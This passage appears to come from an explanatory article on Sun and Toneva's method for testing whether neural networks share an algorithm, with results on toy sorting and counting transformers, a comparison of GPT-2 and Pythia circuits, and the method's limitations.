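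Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers built to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10. They wrote six programs for this, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. Networks with the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

They also compared how language models identify who receives something. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If a small model and a large one share an algorithm, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one.

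This approach doesn't require choosing an algorithm or an alignment map, but the underlying difficulties remain. Creating the variants requires knowing which parts of a language model are irrelevant to the task, and Sun and Toneva took this from published circuits, which may not be unique. The similarity measure is linear, so two networks that encode the same variables in different nonlinear ways could appear to use different algorithms. A high score also doesn't identify the shared algorithm, so researchers still have to test any claim about a particular algorithm on at least one of the networks.
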